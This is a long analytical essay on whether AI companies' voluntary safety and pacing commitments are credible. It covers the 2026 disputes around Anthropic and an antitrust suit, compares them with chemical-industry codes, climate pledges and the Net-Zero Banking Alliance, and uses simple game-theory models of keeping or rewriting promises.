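People who have worked at a company can sometimes judge its sincerity better than its critics can. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, thought its efforts were genuine but its conduct was irresponsible. In his view, Anthropic understood the stakes but was "locked in a race to get there first". If he is right, proof that Anthropic meant its endorsement would not reassure anyone about its future conduct.

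### The "MisAnthropic" statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, at least 80 public figures signed a short statement against the company. They wrote that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could put too much power in a few hands and slip out of people's control, "yet races to build it first", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They accused it of undercutting its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation", and concluded that it "is not a safe AI company".

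The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released the statement, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, posted it on its site. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) notes that the text doesn't identify its author. The institute had been friendlier in June, when Anthropic warned about self-improving AI. According to the institute's site, its president, Anthony Aguirre, then cited AI companies' growing recognition that a pause or slowdown in some kinds of development was crucial.

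The charge about safety pledges has the firmest support, since anyone can compare the versions of Anthropic's policy and see that the company dropped its pause commitment in February. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that the revision wasn't a U-turn. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, also said that the company's leaders warn about recursive self-improvement in public but boast of it "in private" to investors as a competitive advantage. However, Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reported that Anthropic made this boast in a public filing, which described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next.

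The charge about regulation is harder to judge. The Center for AI Safety said that Anthropic had resisted several bills, including New York's RAISE Act and SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It also said that Anthropic had privately favored letting federal rules override state ones. Exame found a more mixed record. Anthropic had proposed changes to SB 1047 and then judged that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it did not formally support the bill, and it publicly supported SB 53 in 2025. The center answers that Anthropic supports rules it already meets and resists those that would limit its plans.

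The leaked draft bill gives the center some support, because it would have overridden state laws on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft overrode so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. Cimino replied that Anthropic had said since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only with a very strong federal standard. Anthropic had taken that position publicly, so the dispute is over whether the draft's standard was strong enough.

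Both the names on the list and those missing from it are hard to interpret. Campaigners for slowing AI signed beside people who want it to go faster, such as Guillaume Verdon, an entrepreneur known online as Beff Jezos. Another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic. A competitor's signature makes the number of signatures a weaker guide to expert opinion, though it doesn't make the charge false. The researcher Nathan Lambert didn't sign because he thought the text too strong, while Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that some organizations had agreed in private but feared for their relationships or funding.

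Anthropic didn't immediately reply to The National's request for comment and has apparently not answered the statement directly since. Amodei published a long post a week later, but he was responding to an Axios article and denying that people should "surrender human free will" to AI. He conceded in the post that "we may want limits" on recursive self-improvement but didn't specify where to set them, according to The Standard's *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026).

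CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers from Anthropic's conduct that it plans to race to build the most capable AI it can control, then use its lead to do alignment research. If that is the plan, Anthropic could endorse a slowdown in July and race in October without contradicting itself. CA23 concedes that commercial success helps a company influence policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its rivals' safety practices, but expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month.

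### False names, second thoughts and borrowed authority

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published "Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Anyone could sign through a form on the institute's website. Within days the list included the names of China's president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun wrote that he had not signed and disagreed with the letter's premise.

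The institute removed false names and stopped displaying new signatures while it caught up on checking them. It said it had directly verified the prominent names near the top. The false names gave opponents an easy way to dismiss the letter, although its argument didn't depend on them and well-known people such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio really had signed. Sending each signatory a confirmation message before displaying the name would have prevented most of the trouble.

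Some genuine signatories qualified their support. Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI, wrote soon afterwards that he didn't think a six-month pause was the best idea and didn't agree with everything in the letter. Elon Musk signed in the same month that he incorporated xAI, which he announced in July. Neither formally withdrew. An open letter imposes no duty on its signatories, so someone who has second thoughts has little reason to ask for removal and stays on the list. Amodei, who didn't support the pause idea in 2023, wrote in 2026 that it had "made little sense back then", because the models were too weak for extra time to teach researchers much.

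An authentic endorsement does not always commit the signer's organization. An engineer who signs "Pacing the Frontier" speaks only for herself, but readers may reasonably take a chief executive's signature as the company's. Altman promised on his personal X account that OpenAI would admit evaluators, writing in the first person plural. He plainly had the power to commit the company, but his post did not define terms such as "employee-like access" precisely enough for anyone to hold OpenAI to the promise.

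### The lawsuit that treats endorsement as collusion

Four subscribers to AI services treated these statements as a binding deal and sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, on 18 September 2026. They filed in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed class of paying customers across the United States. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow their development and that this lowers the value of a subscription. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs date most of the alleged coordination to 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him. They trace its beginnings to "Pacing the Frontier", which senior employees of several of the companies had signed.

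CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the plaintiffs' objection to competitors who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous." The plaintiffs don't object to a company that slows down on its own or, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), to companies that ask Congress or the White House for rules or for an exemption from antitrust law.

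US antitrust law punishes agreements between competitors, but similar conduct alone doesn't prove an agreement. The public record of 12 September shows agreement in the everyday sense, since Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier". But he promised only one concrete step, admitting evaluators, which needn't slow anything, and nobody named a rate of progress, a date or a model to hold back. Amodei had also written that limits on pace would need government support, and suggested that officials issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Unless the plaintiffs find private communications that go further, they will probably struggle to show that the companies agreed on anything definite enough to reduce competition.

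The plaintiffs' case conflicts with the criticism that Anthropic is insincere. Tegmark complains that the companies talk about slowing down and then race, while the plaintiffs' case requires that the same companies agreed to slow down and were ready to do so. The companies had not responded to the suit by 19 September, and apparently no court had ruled on it by early December.

### Which disputes changed anything?

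| Dispute | Record that made it possible | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's missing list of White House commitments, 2025 | The earlier content of its web page | Anthropic reaffirmed the pledge and promised a new section on the page |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Public dates for the release and the model card; a list of Seoul signatories | Google denied a breach |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | The published framework; Altman's dated statement that the model was High | OpenAI conceded that its wording was ambiguous |
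| Anthropic's draft bill | The leaked text | Anthropic said it would revise the part on state laws |
| The "MisAnthropic" statement | Old versions of Anthropic's policy; its filing for investors | The share listing went ahead |
| False names in 2023 | A public list that people could check for their own names | The institute removed names and tightened its checks |
| The antitrust suit | A dated essay and public replies from named executives | No known ruling |

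The disputes that led to a correction were about a web page, a list of names and a draft. In each case someone could point to a particular passage or entry, and the organization could easily fix it in a few days. None of the disputes in the table led a company to withhold a model, although the complaints about Gemini and GPT-5.3-Codex were ultimately about whether to do so.

Altman's post made the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint much easier to bring, because the Midas Project only had to compare the framework's requirements with the safeguards OpenAI had announced. OpenAI could have been vaguer about the model's level, and the group would then have had to show that the model was dangerous enough to reach High, which would have required tests it couldn't run.

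The lawsuit gives companies another reason to be vague. An executive who names a date and a model when endorsing a slowdown gives outsiders something to check, but also gives a plaintiff better evidence of an agreement. A government waiver of the kind Amodei requested would reduce that risk for safety discussions. Until there is one, a company's lawyers will probably prefer endorsements like those of 12 September, which commit nobody to a particular pace.

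## What did earlier industry codes and climate pledges achieve, and how long did they last?

AI commitments are only a few years old, and outsiders can see little of what companies do to keep them. Earlier codes and pledges have a longer record. Economists have followed thousands of American chemical plants through two voluntary programs, and one of the largest climate pledges has already closed.

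| Program | Years | What members promised | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | 1989 onward in the US | More than 100 practices for managing safety and pollution | Toxic releases, because US law required plants to report them |
| 33/50 program | 1991–1995 | Help in halving national releases of 17 toxic chemicals | The same reports |
| UN Global Compact | 2000 onward | Respect for ten principles on human rights, labor, the environment and corruption | Whether a member filed its yearly report |
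| Science Based Targets initiative | 2015 onward | An emissions target in line with climate science | Whether a company submitted its target on time |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | 2021–2025 | Net-zero lending and investment by 2050, with targets for 2030 | The targets and each bank's yearly figures |

### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and in polls most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. The industry's main US trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a code of conduct that began in Canada in the mid-1980s. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet,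 Bregha and Middelkoop.

All of the association's roughly 180 members had to adopt the code. It told them which activities to carry out but not what results to achieve. Its section on pollution called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could meet that requirement by using less paper in its offices.

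Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but had never done so by the time of the study. A member of its board described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association took this approach partly because antitrust rules limit how far competitors can punish one another.

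King and Lenox could test the code because a US law has required larger plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes these reports in its Toxics Release Inventory. King and Lenox used the reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

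They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and product line would normally release in a given year, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that estimate.

Companies in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, were larger, better known and dirtier than others in their lines of business. After 1990 they also improved more slowly than non-members. Toxic releases across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. Progress sped up after the code began, but the acceleration came from non-members, while members improved no faster than before. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn public attention to the companies that stayed outside it.

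### Selection bias

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary code, so members may differ from non-members before the code has any effect. The resulting error, called selection bias, affects comparisons of this kind and most other research on voluntary codes.

Suppose that without a code, dirty plants would cut their releases by 3% a year and clean plants by 6%, and that only the dirty plants join. If the code adds one percentage point to members' cuts, they cut 4% a year and non-members 6%. Comparing the two groups would make the code look harmful even though it worked. The same comparison can make a code look more effective than it was if the companies that join had already planned to clean up.

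King and Lenox dealt with this by also comparing each company with itself before and after it joined. The members' disadvantage was then no longer statistically significant, but this comparison relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore concluded that the code had probably not sped up improvement, but were cautious about saying it had slowed improvement.

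Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used a larger dataset, covering 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They looked for instrumental variables, which are factors that made a company more likely to join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying.

An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates the idea with Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey may make the whole company more likely to join, but it doesn't directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana releases. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could use conditions in New Jersey to estimate how membership affected Louisiana. This method doesn't work for companies with a single plant, so for the full sample they used other information, such as whether a company had belonged to the trade association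 before the code existed.

One study found that plants whose owners took part in Responsible Care released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants whose owners didn't. The plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year, so the difference was equal to roughly four years of reductions.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. In the earlier version, which covered 2,735 plants, a simple comparison put pollution per employee about 20% higher at members' plants. Correcting for selection reduced the gap to between 3% and 5%, which could have been due to chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% fall to a 12% rise, so the published estimate for pollution per employee, a 15.1% rise, lies outside it. The method also assumes that cleaner technology doesn't spread from one of a company's plants to another. The researchers tested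 for problems of this kind and found none, but concede that no test can prove the assumption.

Neither version supports the claim that the code reduced pollution, since the most favorable end of the earlier range is a cut of only 2%.

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much better result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they paired members' plants with similar plants outside the program, they estimated a reduction of only 0.66 per 100. Both estimates point to fewer accidents, and even the smaller one implies savings of $180 million a year.

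Accidents and pollution probably differ because of who they harm. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, so the company has a strong reason to use good advice on preventing one. Cutting routine releases mostly benefits the neighbors. King and Lenox expected a code to spread good practice most easily when the practice also profits the company adopting it.

### What changed when outsiders began to check

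Responsible Care changed after this criticism. When the Duke Chronicle reported on Michael Lenox's research in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a program representative replied that a new management system had replaced the old codes. The association had also added a compulsory security program with outside verification. From 2005, members needed independent certification that they met the requirements.

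Certification removed the weakness that critics had cited most often, but researchers have not found that it improved results. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared changes after 2005 at members' plants and other chemical plants, and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, applied the same approach to 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents.

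One likely reason for the disappointing result is that certifiers only checked that companies had management systems. A company can have a complete system for handling waste, with trained staff and up-to-date records, and still release as much as before. There may also have been an average effect too small to detect, and members may already have been preventing the accidents that good management can prevent.

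Andrew King is more positive about the change. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. That may be true of how the program is run, but the later studies don't show it for emissions or accidents.

King and Lenox thought the American nuclear industry had a better arrangement. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations also sets standards for its members, but a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, stands behind it. The institute has twice shown the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Nuclear operators were also few and faced little price competition, so other industries may find the arrangement hard to copy.

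No such regulator backs the auditors that AI companies are to hire under the White House Accord. The chemical industry's experience raises the question of whether these auditors will test what a company's controls achieve or only confirm that they exist.

### The 33/50 program

While the chemical industry was introducing its code, the EPA started a voluntary program. It asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. According to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, some companies had already gone straight to the EPA and promised to do better after an advertisement named them as major polluters.

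The EPA invited more than 8,000 companies, and between 1,200 and 1,300 joined. It set no target for individual companies and no penalty for those that refused, dropped out or missed the goal. Members received certificates and a mention in EPA reports. The EPA called participation "enforcement neutral", according to Innes and Sam (2008), so companies could not expect easier treatment from inspectors for joining or harsher treatment for declining.

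The EPA says the program met its goal a year early. According to EPA figures in *Is there Life after Death?* (Hoang, McGuire and Prakash, 2016), participants cut their releases of the 17 chemicals by 51%, and other companies cut theirs by 38%. If the other companies are a fair guide to what participants would have done without the program, most of the reduction would probably have happened anyway. The EPA also counted reductions from 1988, three years before it launched the program.

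Economists have disagreed for more than two decades about whether the 33/50 Program caused the remaining difference. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, compared chemical companies that joined with those that did not. After correcting for selection, they found that participation significantly reduced toxic releases from 1991 to 1993. They also found that companies joined partly to gain public recognition and to avoid the costs of liability and compliance under mandatory rules. Participation lowered companies' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profits.

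Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, studied 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program. Releases fell both at plants that made their own commitments and at those that didn't, and the commitments didn't explain the fall. But Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program*, also used plant-level data and found that participants cut their releases significantly faster.

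The difference comes largely from whom each study treats as a non-participant.

- Khanna and Damon compared companies, so a company counted as a participant even if only one of its plants was taking action. This can hide part of an effect.
- Vidovic and Khanna compared plants within companies that had joined. If a company honored its pledge by cutting releases at all its plants, this method would show no effect, because the plants in the comparison group would have improved too.
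- Bi and Khanna, in their work on participating plants, included plants whose parent companies had never joined. They found a weaker effect when they used company-level information instead, which supports the idea that earlier studies had blurred it.

Vidovic and Khanna designed their study to exclude the benefit of good publicity, which goes to the parent company. Their result therefore shows that a plant's own commitment added little, but is weaker evidence about whether the company's public pledge mattered.

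Hoang and colleagues studied about 20,000 facilities to see what happened after the EPA ended the program in 1995. They estimate that participants cut releases of the 17 chemicals by as much as 66% because of the program while it ran, and by a further 20% to 30% between 1996 and 2013. Participants also cut releases of hundreds of chemicals that the program didn't cover. The researchers attribute this to lasting changes in how the companies worked, since participants adopted more ways of preventing waste at its source.

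These results may also reflect selection bias. Companies that keep cutting pollution for 18 years after a pledge expires, including pollution the pledge never mentioned, may have taken pollution seriously anyway. Comparing participants with non-participants before and after the program helps only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Hoang and colleagues tried several estimators, but no statistical method can fully rule out unmeasured differences in attitude.

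33/50 probably did some good, though less than the EPA claimed, and the case that it reduced pollution is stronger than the case for Responsible Care. Neither program punished anyone, and the same law required public reporting of releases in both cases, so neither penalties nor reporting can explain the difference. The clearest differences are that 33/50 had a numerical goal, a list of chemicals and a final date, and that the EPA, which asked for the cuts, also wrote and enforced the mandatory rules. The EPA promised not to use that power against companies that refused, but companies knew it could regulate the chemicals later.

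### The UN Global Compact and its yearly reports

The United Nations launched the Global Compact in 2000. Companies that join promise to respect a set of principles, now ten, on human rights, labor, the environment and corruption. The Compact doesn't inspect the companies. It mainly requires each one to report yearly on what it has done, in a document called a Communication on Progress.

The Compact publicly labels a company "non-communicating" if it misses its filing deadline. If the company still hasn't filed after another year, the Compact expels it and publishes its name. The Compact has expelled thousands of companies this way, many of them small, so it has used its sanction far more than the chemical association did.

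But the sanction is for failing to report. A company that files a vague or flattering report keeps its membership, while a careful small business that forgets to report for two years loses it. The list of expelled companies is therefore poor evidence of which members broke the principles.

Berliner and Prakash (2015) tested whether members of the UN Global Compact behaved better than non-members. They followed roughly 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010 and used several methods to correct for selection. Their title, *“Bluewashing” the Firm?*, refers to companies that use the blue of the UN flag to improve their image. Members did worse than non-members on the costly and fundamental aspects of human rights and environmental performance, and improved only on more superficial ones. Berliner and Prakash conclude that without monitoring or enforcement, members could gain goodwill from belonging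 without making expensive changes.

The result applies to American companies, which are a minority of the Compact's members. A company in a country with weaker laws and less public scrutiny might learn more from joining. The same researchers had already concluded in *The United Nations global compact* (2014) that the Compact had not shown it could improve its members' conduct across the board, though they hoped its leaders would redesign it.

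The Compact has nevertheless lasted for a quarter of a century. Companies have little reason to leave, because membership costs little, the duties are easy to meet and few people campaign against it. Responsible Care has lasted even longer, partly because a chemical company that abandoned the code would also have had to leave the trade association and lose the benefit of its lobbying.

### How the Net-Zero Banking Alliance fell apart

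The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which 43 banks founded in April 2021 with the help of the UN's environment program, asked more of its members. They promised to bring the emissions from their lending and investment to net zero by 2050, with removals balancing any remaining emissions, and to follow a path consistent with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. Each bank had to set 2030 targets within 18 months of joining, starting with the most polluting industries among its customers, and then report its emissions every year. Because these duties had dates and numbers, outsiders could check them more easily than most of the promises in AI safety frameworks.

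The alliance grew to more than 140 banks. GLS, a small German bank with strict ethical rules, left in 2023 because other members were still financing new fossil fuel projects. But the alliance faced more serious pressure from people who thought it was doing too much.

In October 2022 the attorneys general of 19 US states began investigating six large American banks over their membership in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. They regarded the alliance as an agreement among competitors to deny credit to fossil fuel companies. A similar alliance for insurers lost most of its largest members in 2023, after state officials raised antitrust concerns, and closed the next year. The American banks did not leave theirs until after Donald Trump won the election in November 2024.

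| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America leave |
| January 2025 | Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase leave; Canada's largest banks begin to follow |
| March 2025 | Several of Japan's largest financial groups leave |
| April 2025 | The remaining members vote to loosen the 1.5°C requirement |
| July and August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays and UBS leave |
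| 27 August 2025 | The alliance pauses its work and asks members to vote on becoming a source of guidance without members |
| 3 October 2025 | The alliance announces that it is closing at once |

In April 2025, members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance voted to drop the requirement that they align their lending with 1.5°C of warming. They could instead aim for well below 2°C while striving for 1.5°C, as in the Paris Agreement. The change made membership easier for banks that found the old target too expensive, but it did little for banks worried about being listed as members, because officials in Texas and Missouri objected to the alliance itself. Three of Europe's largest banks left within four months of the vote.

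The order of events suggests that politics mattered more than legal doctrine. The states had raised their antitrust argument two years before the first large American bank left, and no court had accepted it. In late 2024, however, the federal government was about to share the states' hostility. Most of the banks, including Wells Fargo, said they would pursue their climate goals on their own, but in February 2025 Wells Fargo dropped its target of net-zero financed emissions by 2050.

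The evidence that membership changed what banks did is weak. The economists Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez studied lending in 19 European countries and found in 2024 that banks with climate commitments had not changed their lending or interest rates any differently from banks without them. The committed banks' customers were also no more likely to set climate targets. As in the chemical industry, selection was strong, with large banks and those with more polluting customers more likely to make a commitment.

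The alliance's organizers could fairly reply that four years is a short time to change a bank's loans. The first targets were for 2030, so the alliance closed more than four years before anyone could tell whether its members had met them.

The banks' experience is relevant to the antitrust suit over an alleged slowdown in AI because it shows that companies can abandon a joint promise long before a judge decides whether it is lawful. However, the banks faced state officials with investigative powers and, soon, a hostile federal government, which is a much greater threat than a suit by a few customers.

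### How the Science Based Targets initiative removed companies that missed deadlines

Four organizations, including the UN Global Compact and the conservation group WWF, founded the Science Based Targets initiative in 2015. It checks whether companies' plans to cut emissions are in line with climate science and publishes each company's status on its website. Unlike the bank alliance, it judges each company's targets separately, so its members don't have to agree on anything with their competitors.

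From 2019 the initiative ran a campaign in which companies promised to set long-term net-zero targets and had 24 months to submit them. In March 2024, after the last deadline had passed, it marked the promises of 239 companies, including Microsoft, Unilever and Walmart, as "commitment removed". These were nearly a quarter of the roughly 1,045 companies that had joined the campaign.

The label is a weaker guide to a company's emissions than it may seem. Some of the 239 had shorter-term targets that the initiative had already approved, and these stayed in force. A company could lose its net-zero commitment while cutting emissions quickly, or keep its place by submitting a good target and then ignoring it. As with the Global Compact, the sanction was for a missed submission. But the initiative applied it even to large and famous companies, which it might have been tempted to spare because it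 depends on their goodwill.

The removal also left a useful record, because anyone looking up one of these companies could see that it had made a promise and missed the deadline. The European Commission's list of companies that signed its AI code keeps no such record when a name disappears.

In April 2024, a month after the removals, the initiative's board announced that companies would be able to count carbon credits and similar certificates, which pay for cuts made elsewhere, toward reducing emissions in their supply chains. Those emissions are often the largest part of a company's total and the hardest to cut. Many of the initiative's staff protested that the board had bypassed the proper procedure and called for the chief executive to resign. The initiative then said that its standards had not changed and that any revision would go through the usual process. In July the chief executive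 announced that he was stepping down, citing personal reasons.

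## When does a company have reason to keep a promise it can rewrite?

The Science Based Targets initiative could mark a company's promise as removed because the initiative, not the company, kept the list of promises. An AI company usually edits its own promises, so it needs some other reason to honor one that has become expensive to keep.

Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that a promise worth making today may not be worth keeping later. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, analyzed it for governments, and inflation is the best-known example. A government announces that it will keep inflation low, and workers who believe it accept small wage rises. Once wages are settled, a little more inflation would reduce unemployment for a while, so the government is tempted to allow it. Workers who expect this demand larger rises from the start, and the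 country gets high inflation without the extra jobs. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004), this can happen even if the government has the same goals as its citizens, because only its circumstances have changed.

A pause commitment has the same structure. Its benefits come early, when it attracts recruits, reassures customers and perhaps persuades lawmakers that they can wait. The burden comes later, when a model is ready but its safeguards aren't. By then the company has had most of the benefits, and it can sincerely conclude that the old promise was a mistake. In his November essay, Amodei called pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable but added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe when they would have the most to lose by stopping.

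### Two companies and a penalty

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to a standard game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the version below, two companies each choose whether to restrain their development or race. The table shows illustrative payoffs for one company.

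| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company restrains** | 8 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 10 | 3 |

Racing pays more in both columns, so both companies race and get 3, although each would get 8 if both held back.

Now suppose both companies have signed a promise to restrain. If one races anyway, outsiders catch it with probability q, and it then loses L in customers, staff or goodwill. Its expected loss is F = q × L. Let p be the chance that the rival restrains.

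- Keeping the promise brings 8p on average.
- Breaking it brings 10p + 3(1 − p) − F, which equals 7p + 3 − F.
- Keeping it therefore pays only if p is greater than 3 − F.

The next table sets L at 4.

| Chance of being caught (q) | Expected loss (F) | When keeping the promise pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | Never, since p would have to exceed 1 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | If p is above 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | If p is above 0.2 |
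| 0.8 | 3.2 | Always |

At q = 0.5, a company breaks its promise even if it is almost certain that its rival will keep its own. At q = 0.7, it keeps the promise if it thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that its rival will too. A modest improvement in detection can therefore change what both companies do, but only within a fairly narrow range.

Trust also matters only within that range. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines wrote that he signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. In the game, such a statement raises p. But if F is below 2, even complete trust doesn't help, because a company that is sure its rival will restrain still gains by racing. The companies also can't simply raise p by agreeing to slow down together, because courts could treat that as an agreement between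 competitors to restrict output, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight.

Real companies, unlike those in the game, meet again. If a rival responds to a breach by racing in the next round, the offender's payoff in that round falls from 8 to 3. That loss of 5 is larger than the 2 the offender gained, so the prospect of future dealings can sustain a promise without any public penalty. But the prize for racing, which the game holds fixed, may grow. If AI that speeds up AI research made a lead worth 14 instead of 10, a company with an F of 2.8 would race even against a rival certain to restrain, because 14 − 2.8 is 11.2, more than the 8 it would get by restraining. A company could therefore keep a promise for years and break it when it was most needed.

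A payoff of 0 for restraining alone is also too low. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems. Some of that work would be valuable whatever its rivals did. If restraining alone were worth 1, the company would do better to keep the promise whenever F exceeded 2, regardless of p. With L at 4, any q above 0.5 would be enough.

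### Clubs and shared reputation

The size of L depends on who cares about the promise and how much. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, the political scientists Potoski and Prakash (2005) describe voluntary codes as clubs, whose members pay to meet the club's standards and in return share its good name, which non-members can't use. Their example is ISO 14001, an international standard for how a company manages its effect on the environment. Setting up the required system and having an outsider audit it cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility. Among nearly 3,700 American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, they found that those with ISO 14001 certificates complied with regulations better than they would have without joining.

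That is a better result than researchers found for Responsible Care's certificates. Potoski and Prakash suggest that outside audits deter deliberate violations while the management system catches accidental ones, though they have no direct evidence for this explanation.

King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, explain the same certificates without relying on a shared reputation. They argue that suppliers get certified to show buyers something the buyers can't see for themselves, so they expected more certification among suppliers whose buyers were far away or in other countries. They draw on the economist Michael Spence, who argued that college diplomas can identify productive workers even if college teaches them nothing, as long as diplomas are harder for unproductive people to get. By this test, publishing a safety framework is a weak signal,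 because a careless company can write one about as easily as a careful one. Admitting evaluators who can question staff is a stronger signal, because a company with something to hide risks much more by doing so.

L is smaller if the reputation belongs to the club, because the other members bear part of the damage when one of them breaks a promise. Suppose the public responds to a breach by trusting both companies less, and the loss of 4 splits evenly between them. The offender then loses only 2, so even certain detection isn't enough to make it keep its promise. Amodei wrote in September that every leading AI company should act as if the Hugging Face attack "had happened to them". That is a sensible attitude for the others, but if the public spreads the blame in the same way, the company responsible loses less. A club can prevent this by expelling the offender, which the chemical industry's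 association had never done when King and Lenox studied it.

Clubs also have a problem with size. *Green Clubs* (van 't Veld and Kotchen, 2010) describes a tension between congestion, where each new member can dilute the benefit of belonging, and free-riding, where outsiders enjoy the cleaner air without paying for it. Potoski and Prakash add that if everyone joins, membership no longer distinguishes anyone. A code on AI safety needs every leading developer to join, so it will probably give its members little advantage over one another.

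Recruits can reward an individual company for a responsible practice, and Amodei says rivals notice when candidates choose Anthropic for that reason. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may cite such a practice to fit in at Anthropic. In that case, other companies would overestimate how much staff care about it, and a company that dropped the practice might lose fewer people than it feared.

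### Changelogs, outside checks and vague wording

A company that no longer wants to keep a promise can break it or rewrite it, and it will prefer whichever option it expects to lose less by. Good checks on conduct are therefore of limited use if the company can quietly change the text first. Suppose evaluators would catch a breach 70% of the time, but outsiders would notice a weakened clause only 30% of the time. If the company's loss when either is detected, L, is 4, it expects to lose 2.8 by breaking the promise and 1.2 by rewriting it, so it rewrites it. The 30% figure is a rough stand-in from Zhu, who found on a strict count that companies identified, in their own accounts, 30% of the commitments they weakened.

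A complete changelog closes this gap, but one that lists only categories of change doesn't. When Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, for example, it announced that it was dropping hard unilateral commitments as a class. According to Zhu, the announcement didn't mention one of the removed commitments, which was about deleting model weights. A changelog also can't make people care about a change. If the public forgives an announced change more readily than a broken promise, so that L is 2 for a revision, then F is only 2 even when detection is certain.

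Outside checks can affect both q and p. An evaluator inside a company makes a breach more likely to be discovered, and if the evaluator can publish, rivals learn that the company is keeping its word. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making any commitment to pacing verifiable, and compares them with the supervisors regulators place inside banks. An evaluator who must keep the training schedule secret may still deter the company from a breach, but does much less to reassure its rivals.

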